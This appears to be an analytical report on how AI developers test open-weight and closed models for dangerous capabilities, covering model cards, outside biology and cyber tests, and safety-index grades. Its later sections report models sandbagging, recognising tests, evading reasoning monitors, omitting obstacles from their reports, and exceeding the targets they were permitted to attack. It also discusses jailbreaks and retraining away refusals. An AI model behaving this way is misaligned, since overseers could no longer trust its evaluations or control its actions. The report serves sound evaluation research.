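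But the strongest open-weight model may already be too dangerous. DeepSeek could then publish a slightly weaker model as L1 without checking whether it crossed a red line. If several companies used the same tiers, only the first to reach each new level of capability would have to analyse the danger, and the others could follow with ordinary tests. DeepSeek's own releases could have the same effect, since an L2 model whose weights it publishes may become the new standard for L1.

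DeepSeek makes some allowance for the problem of many small steps that Wallace and colleagues described. According to 程, when its evaluators estimate a risk, they must record a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of the harm. A fixed limit on an open-weight model's capabilities would address the problem more directly, because a rival's release could not raise the limit.

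The tests may also put a model in too low a tier. As 赵 describes them, DeepSeek switches off the service-level protection to test the model as outsiders would receive it. That doesn't show what the model could do after someone trained away its refusals. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions about biological threats, and on that test alone it would have looked like an L1 model. The retrained version matched the best open-weight models, which would have made it L2. DeepSeek would need to test a retrained version to catch such a difference.

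Refusals by rival models could cause the opposite error. DeepSeek can test closed models only through their developers' services, where filters and refusals may lower the scores. Its own model would then seem closer to the frontier than it was, and DeepSeek might make the more cautious mistake of putting it in a higher tier than necessary.

At L3, DeepSeek's decision depends on whether experts judge the safety margin large enough, with no numerical limit. Judgement may be unavoidable, because nobody can convert scores on a few tests into a reliable probability of disaster, but it also gives a company room to approve a model it badly wants to release. Future model cards must list the risk areas covered, summarise the results and give the reasons for publication. But DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the margin, so outsiders would have trouble checking the most difficult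 decisions. OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds for High create the same problem.

The policy's status is also uncertain. On 4 December, the day after publication, 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and relied on copies users had saved. Its report gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting or reconsidering the document, and either way it has had no time to show how it would apply the rules to a major release.

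### Other developers' rules for open weights

ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's policy as the first in China designed specifically for open-weight distribution. However, the framework by Z.ai and Concordia AI also sets a stricter standard for open weights than for hosting. It calls for testing what a well-resourced user could achieve by fine-tuning, which is, as written, more demanding than testing the model with its filters off. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 does not show whether the company met this standard.

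OpenAI used the same definition of High for gpt-oss as for its hosted models, but in practice it appears to have set a stricter bar for gpt-oss. It treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and still offered it as a hosted product, because it could surround the product with safeguards. For gpt-oss, it tried to show that the model would stay below High even after a skilled attacker had retrained it. This did not commit OpenAI to never publishing the weights of a High model. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued, and thought developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

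Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights, according to 观察者网. If this works, it will protect downloaded copies as well as hosted ones. But Casper and colleagues warn that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, and that researchers don't yet know how well filtering the training data can separate the skills needed for attack from those needed for defence. To find out whether the reduction lasts, Alibaba and Tencent would have to try to train the lost ability back into the models before publishing them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

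## What do the latest model cards report about testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long accounts of how they and outside organisations tested their newest closed models. Z.ai's card for the open-weight model GLM-5.3 reports much less about safety. Even the long cards are hard to interpret, because developers mostly use different tests, the newest models get full marks on some tests, and some models show signs of recognising that they are being tested.

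### Four releases compared

The table below covers three closed releases and one open-weight release from August to November 2026. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra through ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and an API, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic offers the same model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

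OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on outside tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and by Apollo Research, a safety lab. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists a METR report on Mythos's capabilities among the contents of Anthropic's card.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
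| Release model | hosted | hosted, with access to Mythos restricted | hosted | downloadable |
| Launch | early September | 9 November | 17 November | 14 August; weights on 28 August |
| Risk areas include | biology, cyberattacks, misaligned behaviour | biology, cyberattacks, autonomy, influence campaigns | biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, misaligned behaviour | cyberattacks |
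| Tests of safeguards | jailbreaks, prompt injection | harmful requests, prompt injection | jailbreaks | not reported |
| Outside testers | AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio | METR | AISI, SecureBio, Sequitur Research | selected security partners had early access |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page.

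Three cards from two closed developers and one open-weight model are too small a sample to represent either group. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that xAI published its first extensive card only with Grok 4.6.

Anthropic's use of two names makes it harder to tell which version its testers examined. Its *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes them as two configurations of the same model. Tests of Mythos's capabilities therefore also apply to the model behind Fable, though tests of Fable's safeguards are little evidence about Mythos.

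OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card on the day it released the model. Anthropic had published its card for Fable and Mythos 5.2 by 11 November, two days after launch, when Mowshowitz reviewed it. Most outsiders could therefore examine the test results only once the models were in use. Both companies host their models, so they could still respond to what critics found.

### Eighteen days of outside biology tests

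The biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are an example of a deep evaluation. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the non-profit access on 26 October. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and finished its report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

SecureBio tested several versions of the same model with different safeguards. Some had all the safeguards of the finished product. One lacked the filters that OpenAI runs on its servers, but OpenAI had still trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Another, which OpenAI never released, had neither the filters nor the refusal training.

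The most important finding came from testing an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without filters. Companies that make DNA to order check orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI agent will help someone evade those checks. The early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, while previous models tested without filters, including GPT-6 Astra, refused all of them. In some cases the new model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, but SecureBio warns that the same help could work for a harmful sequence.

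After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The filters in the finished product blocked all the requests both before and after the update, so ordinary users would probably not have noticed the fault, and a test of the finished product alone would have missed it. The fault would have mattered if someone had got past the filters, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer. If OpenAI had published the weights, everyone who downloaded them would have received a version that almost always helped with such requests.

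SecureBio also tried to get the best performance it could from the model. OpenAI suggested ways to do this, but SecureBio chose its own methods. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the version without filters scored about 61%, compared with about 22% for experts and 58% for GPT-6 Astra. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on another test and worse on two more. When SecureBio asked the model to rebuild published biology AI tools from the papers describing them, its versions sometimes did better than the originals.

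These knowledge scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so refusals can't lower them as they did for the released gpt-oss. Excluding those questions could introduce a smaller error if a model mostly refuses the hardest or most dangerous ones, because the score would then measure only its ability on the rest. Testing a version with no safeguards largely avoids this error.

### What OpenAI's own card adds

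OpenAI also ran its own biology tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, notes that the card covers biological capabilities on pages 7 to 22, and quotes its descriptions of three unusual tests. In one, called Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the model could not have memorised the answers. With so few experiments, however, a few lucky guesses could noticeably change the score.

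Another test, EUREKA-Bench, measures whether the model can invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. It grades a method's novelty separately from its accuracy. In the third test, by Sequitur Research, the model had to complete as much as it could of a simulated laboratory project. The project involved modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms and planning how to check the results. A simulation is much cheaper than a trial with people in a real laboratory, but it can't show whether the work would succeed there.

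The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess whether a model reaches the company's High and Critical levels from "additional informational assessments". Readers can find the reasons for the model's rating in the first group. OpenAI calls two tests, Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench, exploratory. Such tests can reveal a new danger, but including many of them doesn't make the rating more reliable.

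OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, according to the passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The card includes unfavourable results that a company would have had little reason to publish if it wanted only to advertise its models. The new models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

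### What GLM-5.3's card leaves out

Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3, by contrast, reports performance scores but no tests of the safeguards. It doesn't show whether the model refuses harmful requests or how much retraining would make it stop refusing.

A security engineer may see GLM-5.3's gain on ExploitBench as a reason to use the model, while someone worried about attackers may see it as a warning. To judge the risk, both would need to know how the model responds when a user asks for help with an attack. Readers can't tell from the card whether GLM-5.3 refuses as few dangerous requests as the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra did.

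The difference in calendar time may be small. SecureBio finished its final report 18 days after getting access, four days more than the two weeks Z.ai said it had added for safety evaluation. But SecureBio described which versions it tested, what it found and what OpenAI changed in response.

The short card at least lets readers trace the increase in hacking ability to later training. Outsiders can also run the missing tests on the published weights, though mostly too late to influence the release. By contrast, SecureBio needed a special version from OpenAI to test GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards.

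### What a card's length shows

Campsie and colleagues write for Free Systems, an online publication that collects model cards. In September 2026 their collection had 22 cards totaling about 476,000 words, which would take almost 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The cards averaged about 21,600 words, and those called system cards averaged 30,700.

These averages mainly describe a few companies. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online version of the collection, has since grown to 28 cards, including nine from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic but only one each from DeepSeek and Moonshot. OpenAI's longest card, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, below the average for system cards. Campsie and colleagues found that Anthropic's cards were the longest on average.

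A long model card is some evidence of effort, but much weaker evidence that the company tested for a particular danger. Pages 20 to 70 of the GPT-6 Astra card cover alignment and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, and the assessment of dangerous capabilities begins on page 71.

Much of the text also confirms what readers would expect. Mowshowitz skips many passages in the GPT-6.2 card for this reason, while accepting that they need to be there in case something goes wrong. They can later serve as a record of what the company knew when it released the model. But the one-sentence finding that one version refused only 2.1% of dangerous requests is more informative than many pages of routine passed tests.

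Companies often compare a new model with their own previous one. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk situations. That comparison doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra is safer than a rival's model. Campsie and colleagues found that two releases can both include extensive tables of results but have few tests in common. Even when companies use the same test, they may give the model different tools, let it reason for longer or use only some of the tasks.

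The number of attempts allowed per task can by itself reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose one company's model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a hacking test, and the company allows one attempt. It will report a score of about 30%. Another company's weaker model has a 20% chance on each attempt, but that company allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the weaker model will solve about 89% of the tasks (1 − 0.8^10). Both scores would be accurate, but a reader who compared them would think the weaker model was far more dangerous.

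Requiring every company to use the same tests would make comparisons easier but could make evaluations worse. Campsie and colleagues point out that companies often introduce new tests because the old ones no longer measure the abilities or risks that concern them. Companies could compromise by running a small set of shared tests under fixed conditions and adding others suited to the particular model.

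### Cards for people who build on open weights

A company that adapts downloaded weights needs different information from someone deciding whether to use a hosted service, because the company may be the last organisation to test the model before the public uses it and has to decide which tests to repeat. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that existing cards serve such companies badly.

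Researchers examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Almost all had a card of some kind, and about three-quarters had safety-specific fields. Only 21% had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model. The researchers also searched the cards for words connected with various risks, and found words related to information security in 288 cards and to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256.

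A keyword search can't measure how much testing took place. A card might mention biological weapons in a list of forbidden uses, or state that the developer had not tested for them, and it would count the same as one with detailed results. The number of cards reporting tests for these dangers could therefore be far below 256.

The search is more useful for comparing how developers write. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain more of the safety words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained fewer. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation between cards, so user demand does not seem to have led developers to write more about safety. Chae and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to each developer's own practices.

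They first complain that many safety sections contain only general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content. Someone building on the model would need to know how the developer tested it, what went wrong and under what conditions the safeguards failed. For example, a model might refuse a direct request but comply when a user presents it as a role-play or works up to it over several messages. A company that knew this could repeat those tests after adapting the model.

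Chae and colleagues also want developers to disclose which other models influenced a new one. Developers often train a model on another model's output, or use another model to grade its answers. The new model may then behave like the other one, including in what it refuses to do. Suppose a hospital adapts an open-weight model whose developer copied its refusals from a hosted model. The hosted model may have relied partly on filters to stop dangerous medical requests, so the copied refusals could be incomplete. The hospital would have more reason to test for this if the model card disclosed that the hosted model was used.

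A proposed standard safety card would cover a model's origins, how the developer trained it to behave, and how its safeguards performed in tests. GLM-5.3's card already identifies the model's base, which covers part of its origins, but it lacks test results for safeguards. A standard card would make such gaps more obvious, although a developer could fill in every heading with vague statements and do no extra testing.

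Better cards would also leave a legal problem unsolved. Chae and colleagues found that 61% of the 500 models had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which give people broad rights to use and change a model. A separate policy against dangerous uses may conflict with those rights, and many people who download a model may never see the policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, for example, but the cards and licences don't mention it. The researchers therefore recommend new licences that restrict use. These would be easier to enforce against a business than against an anonymous attacker.

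Laws may improve some model cards. The European Union's AI Act and a California law require developers to disclose safety risks, but Chae and colleagues note that these duties mainly apply to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations under the EU law and 10^26 under the California law. Developers of smaller open-weight models can largely decide what to report.

### Tests that models have outgrown

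A test stops distinguishing between models when they all score close to the maximum. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (a test of interactive reasoning), and 100% on ExploitBench.

ExploitBench is one of the few tests in the table with results for both an open-weight and a closed model. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, so the test could still measure its improvement over GLM-5.2 and could measure a further one. It can no longer do this for OpenAI's models, because GPT-6.2 Astra could be far better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra and still score no more than 100%. The test also can't measure the full gap between GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3, even if both companies used the same settings.

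Harder tests can help for a while. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in, so a model had to find one. Both Astra models solved it with their cyber safeguards disabled, although AISI considered it the hardest such network it had built. Success on Zero Energy therefore doesn't distinguish the two models, though the time, cost or number of attempts needed might.

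A maximum score still helps a developer determine whether a model has reached a dangerous level. Once OpenAI has decided that a model is Critical for cybersecurity, another test that supports the same conclusion adds little, and OpenAI would do better to spend the time testing whether its safeguards work. However, a test on which a model gets the maximum score can't establish that the model is below some higher level of danger, because it has no tasks hard enough to show the difference.

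This is a bigger problem for an open-weight developer whose model scores close to the maximum. If the model turns out to be more capable than the tests could measure, the developer can't fall back on filters and monitoring, so it has more reason to build a harder test or keep the weights private.

Comparisons with human experts can become uninformative for a similar reason. GPT-6.2 Astra's virology score was almost three times the experts' score, but the older GPT-6 Astra scored nearly as high, so beating the experts doesn't show whether the newer model is more dangerous. SecureBio's mixed results across several tests suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities changed only modestly.

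### Models that recognise tests

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. It may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Either response would make the model look safer than it is.

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the highlights of OpenAI's card that Mowshowitz reproduces. He thinks GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it in its written reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra also did slightly worse on some of OpenAI's biology tests, and he worries that sandbagging might be the reason. The drop alone is weak evidence of sandbagging, since scores can vary by chance and further training can make a model worse at some tasks.

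After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

Finding no failures always leaves some uncertainty. If a model fails none of 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More tests would narrow that range, but only if the model behaved the same way in tests and in real use.

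Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. When it doesn't recognise a test, it misbehaves 5% of the time. Testers would then see misbehaviour in about 0.5% of tests. If they saw five failures in 1,000 tests, a 95% confidence interval would put the true rate between about 0.2% and 1.2%. In real use, where the model has no reason to suspect a test, the rate would be 5%. Running another 10,000 tests of the same kind would narrow the range around 0.5% without bringing it closer to 5%.

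Signs that a model is aware of being tested don't prove that it behaves differently as a result, and a model may mistake real work for a test. If it suspected a test almost all the time, it might also behave well in ordinary use, but developers would then be relying on it never learning to tell the two apart.

OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card on 9 September, six days after publishing it. It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and how a test with a deliberately tempting target related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI added that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should consider the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

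Making tests more realistic is one way to reduce the problem. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating how OpenAI's own staff use Codex. A test based on real work should be harder for a model to recognise than one built around an obvious temptation. But realistic tests may contain fewer opportunities for serious misbehaviour, so testers would need to run many more of them to find a rare fault.

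Testers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to look for comments about being graded. This method fails when a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read this reasoning. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors could still catch particular sabotage attempts when they also see the model's actions, but he expects this protection to weaken.

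Records of real use can reveal problems that a model hid during testing, but a developer has these records only for models it hosts. If downloaded copies of GLM-5.3 behaved well only in tests, Z.ai would have to rely on users to notice and report the bad behavior.

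## Do open-weight developers test less than closed ones?

Companies that publish the weights of their best models report much less testing for dangerous abilities than the leading closed developers, and probably do less too. In a July 2026 comparison of nine companies, all three with an open-weight flagship got an F for risk assessment. But a closed developer also got an F, and all four are outside the United States, so release model may not be the main cause. Outsiders have tested some open-weight models well, but their results came three weeks to two months after release, when nobody could correct the copies people had already downloaded.

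### How the AI Safety Index grades testing

The nine-company comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology. Its staff collected public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

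The risk-assessment domain has six indicators: tests for dangerous capabilities, the elicitation used in those tests, human uplift trials, independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. The experts decided for themselves how to weight them.

| Company | Flagship model | Weights | Home country of company or parent | Risk assessment |
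|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | private | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | private | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | private | United States | C+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | private | United States | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | private | United States | D− |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | private | China | F |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | public | China | F |
| DeepSeek | V4 | public | China | F |
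| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | public | France | F |

### The evidence behind the grades

The institute's grading sheets cover five risk areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misaligned behaviour, and manipulation. OpenAI listed seven of its own biology tests for GPT-5.5, and outside tests by SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists look for ways Opus 4.7 could help someone build a weapon. The sheets contain no results in any of the five areas for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. For GLM-5, the only related figure is a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, which Z.ai presented as a sign of the model's ability, not as part of a risk assessment.

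The same divide appears in elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all described giving their models task-specific tools and extra computing time or attempts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI also reported using versions that refused few or no requests. None of the four companies with an F described any elicitation.

On two of the six indicators, the closed developers did no better than the others. No company reported a human uplift trial of its flagship. Anthropic had run two on its previous model, Opus 4.6. In one of them, experts with doctorates tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. A trial that included Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro had compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet. No company had commissioned an independent review of its evaluations either. METR's review of the tests on gpt-oss, an open-weight model, came closer to one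 than anything the sheets list for GPT-5.5.

Outside testing before release varied more. OpenAI and Google each gave at least one outside tester more than two weeks of continuous access. Meta named eight organisations that had tested Muse Spark or advised on the tests, and said they had finished before most Meta staff could use the model. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after many OpenAI staff were using GPT-5.5, so Meta did better on timing despite its lower grade.

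Z.ai answered that it had not commissioned any outside tests. The survey listed GLM-4.6 as the company's model, but OpenAI and Google answered about newer models than the ones listed for them, so it is unclear which model Z.ai meant.

### What an F means

The experts graded what companies disclosed. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies tell it. Z.ai said that it ran its final safety evaluations on the same version of GLM-5 that it released. If so, Z.ai did run some evaluations, but the institute found no details of them.

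The grades also reflect more than testing. Only companies whose models have no serious potential for harm can get an A, and an F means "no credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". A developer that publishes weights gives up much of its control over harm, so an expert who followed the scale closely could grade it lower than a closed developer that ran the same tests.

The institute asked the experts to use absolute standards, whatever a company's size or location. A company could still get an F for testing a weak model lightly, even if that was sensible given how little danger the model posed.

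The institute campaigns for its own position on AI risk. In another domain, it scores companies on whether they endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. It also chose the indicators and the experts and prepared the evidence. Its views may have affected which tests it considered important, but they are unlikely to explain why the sheets contain no findings for several companies, since anyone can check those gaps against the companies' own documents.

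Earlier evidence shows a similar gap. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) checked companies' reports for tests of what a model can do before the developer adds safeguards and of whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests. Among open-weight models, it found no safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1 and only basic tests of the finished model for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. Meta stated that Llama 3.1, also open-weight, did not meaningfully help malicious users, but gave little detail.

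The closed developers' reports had gaps too. OpenAI reported both kinds of test for o1, but Anthropic reported only the first kind for Claude 3.5, and Google reported only the second for Gemini 1.5. Alibaba had published the less useful kind for Qwen-2.5, since people who download a model can remove its refusals.

### Country, law and capability

The grades can't establish that release model is the cause, because all three open-weight developers could have got an F by chance. Four of the nine companies got an F, and there are 84 ways to choose three companies from the nine, of which only four include no company outside that group. If grades had nothing to do with release model, the chance that all three open-weight developers would get an F would therefore be about 5%.

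The evidence against open-weight developers looks fairly good, but by the same calculation it looks equally good against the Chinese companies, because there are also three of them and they all got an F. The five American companies all did better than an F and the other four all got one, an even sharper split that would happen by chance only once in 126 times. These odds are only illustrative, because the institute did not choose the companies at random and it is easy to find patterns after seeing the grades. More seriously, the Index includes no American company with an open-weight flagship, so it can't separate the effect of release model from that of being American.

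Different laws could explain part of the gap. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, not all of which had taken effect by June 2026, require large developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a model. They must also disclose the results and how much outside testers were involved. China had no binding national rules on how to assess such risks.

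China requires security assessments before companies offer AI services to the public, but Graham Webster of Stanford University points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. A Chinese company might therefore test extensively for regulators and get little credit for it in the Index. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous abilities of large models, but the tests it would require cover only cyberattacks.

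Mistral is harder to explain this way. It is subject to the European Union's AI Act, and Özcan and colleagues note that it had reportedly committed to the EU's Code of Practice by July 2025. The Code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and, with some exceptions, qualified outside testers. Mistral still reported no dangerous-capability tests for its flagship, perhaps partly because the Code is voluntary.

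Capability may also explain the difference, because the most capable models are more likely to be dangerous and their developers therefore have more to test for. When the institute chose the companies in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable, but the institute kept it in the Index because it was still investing in advanced AI.

Z.ai's releases suggest that capability affects how much a company tests. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June and published its weights three days later. With GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking, it waited two weeks for safety testing. The company, country and release model were the same both times. Z.ai may also have been responding to criticism of GLM-5.2, but the longer wait is consistent with developers testing more as their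 models become more dangerous.

Company size explains less of the difference in grades. Alibaba and Meta are much larger than Anthropic, and both got lower grades. Spending on safety could still matter, but the Index has no figures for it.

The grades more closely match whether a company has published a safety framework, a document listing the severe risks the company will test for and what it will do about them. All five companies graded above F had one, and none of the other four did. A framework commits a company to particular tests and makes missing results more noticeable. But it may be a result of the other factors, since a company might write one because the law requires it or because its models have become dangerous.

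### Closed models with thin reports

Keeping a model's weights private does not guarantee thorough testing. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen 3.5 Max private but reported nothing about it in any of the five risk areas. If release model were the main reason for thin reports, we would expect Alibaba's reporting to resemble OpenAI's more than DeepSeek's.

xAI reported more about Grok 4.1, but still much less than the leaders. It tested the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry, its hacking ability, and its tendency to deceive or flatter users. It did not report testing whether Grok could automate AI research, and it did not say which level of risk the model had reached under its own framework. Its card named no outside testers. xAI also excluded the model's behaviour from its programme of rewards for finding faults, which covered only ordinary security problems such as exposed data.

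### Comparing models from the same company

Of the six companies with closed flagships, all but Anthropic had also published the weights of less capable models. Comparing one company's open-weight and closed models removes differences in country and some differences in company culture.

| Company | Open-weight model | Closed model | Reported testing | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1, Llama 4 | Muse Spark | much more for the closed model | date, capability, leadership, safety framework, laws |
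| OpenAI | gpt-oss | GPT-5.5 | more risk areas for the closed model, a stronger simulated attacker for the open one | date, capability |
| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5 | Qwen 3.5 Max | little for either | date, capability |

Meta's reports changed the most. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Meta published the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework. Its 2026 report on Muse Spark devotes more than 50 pages to chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. The experts noticed a change in Meta's attitude to advanced AI after its leadership changed, and Meta had also published a more detailed framework. Any of these changes could have led to more testing even if Meta had published Muse Spark's weights.

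The testing may also have influenced the release model. Meta found that Muse Spark without safeguards reached the company's "high risk" level for chemistry and biology, and that the safeguards reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower. If some of those safeguards were filters on Meta's servers, they would not have protected downloaded copies. A company that tests thoroughly may find a reason to keep its weights private that it would have missed with less testing. Closed models would then tend to have deeper evaluations even if hosting a model did not lead companies to test more.

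OpenAI's two models do not fit the idea that publishing weights leads to less testing. OpenAI made a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss to study the worst case, and the sheets for GPT-5.5, which outsiders can't retrain in the same way, describe no equivalent. But OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for AI self-improvement, which it had left out of the gpt-oss study, and more outside organisations tested GPT-5.5. The gpt-oss study is the best evidence here that a developer may test more because it can't recall a release, though it comes from one company that already had the staff, methods and framework for it.

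Alibaba reported little about either its open-weight or its closed models, which suggests that its general approach to safety reporting mattered more than whether it published the weights. Chae and colleagues likewise found that differences between the model cards of popular open-weight models came mainly from each developer's practices.

Google published the weights of Gemma 4 in April 2026, but the experts graded its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Google's C+ doesn't reflect how it tests open-weight models. Gemma 4 is also much less capable than Gemini, which could explain the difference even if Google's report on Gemma were much shorter. The same problem affects every company in the table, because each published the weights of only its less capable model.

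### The case for testing a weaker model less

Tse and colleagues argue for testing weaker open-weight models less, because these models add little marginal risk. That argument depends on how far the models are behind the frontier and on whether people who would misuse them have access to better ones.

The leading open-weight models are no longer far behind closed ones, at least in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst could solve to others that need an expert, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had put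 the gap at six to ten months.

DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even at release. The case for lighter testing is therefore stronger for V4-Pro than for GLM-5.2.

AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably slightly underestimated them. It also warns that the gap could change, because its comparison does not show whether open-weight developers will soon match the large advances by two closed models in April 2026. The gap may differ in other areas. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

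A bigger weakness in the argument is that a more capable closed model may refuse to help. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in hacking and in areas of biology that could be misused. According to The Next Web, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, but it refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish testing it.

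To estimate how much an open-weight model would add to what attackers can do, a developer should compare it with the best model that already helps with dangerous requests, which may be much weaker than the best model overall. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it. Its release could therefore have enabled attackers to do more, even though better closed models existed.

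Some closed models also help attackers who use the right prompts. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work for many different dangerous requests, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This somewhat strengthens the case for lighter testing of open-weight models, because they add less risk if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But a closed developer can block a jailbreak once it knows about it, while the open-weight model would remain available.

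A developer that looks only at a model's ability would miss how its price affects attackers. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts might be able to afford them only with a cheaper model.

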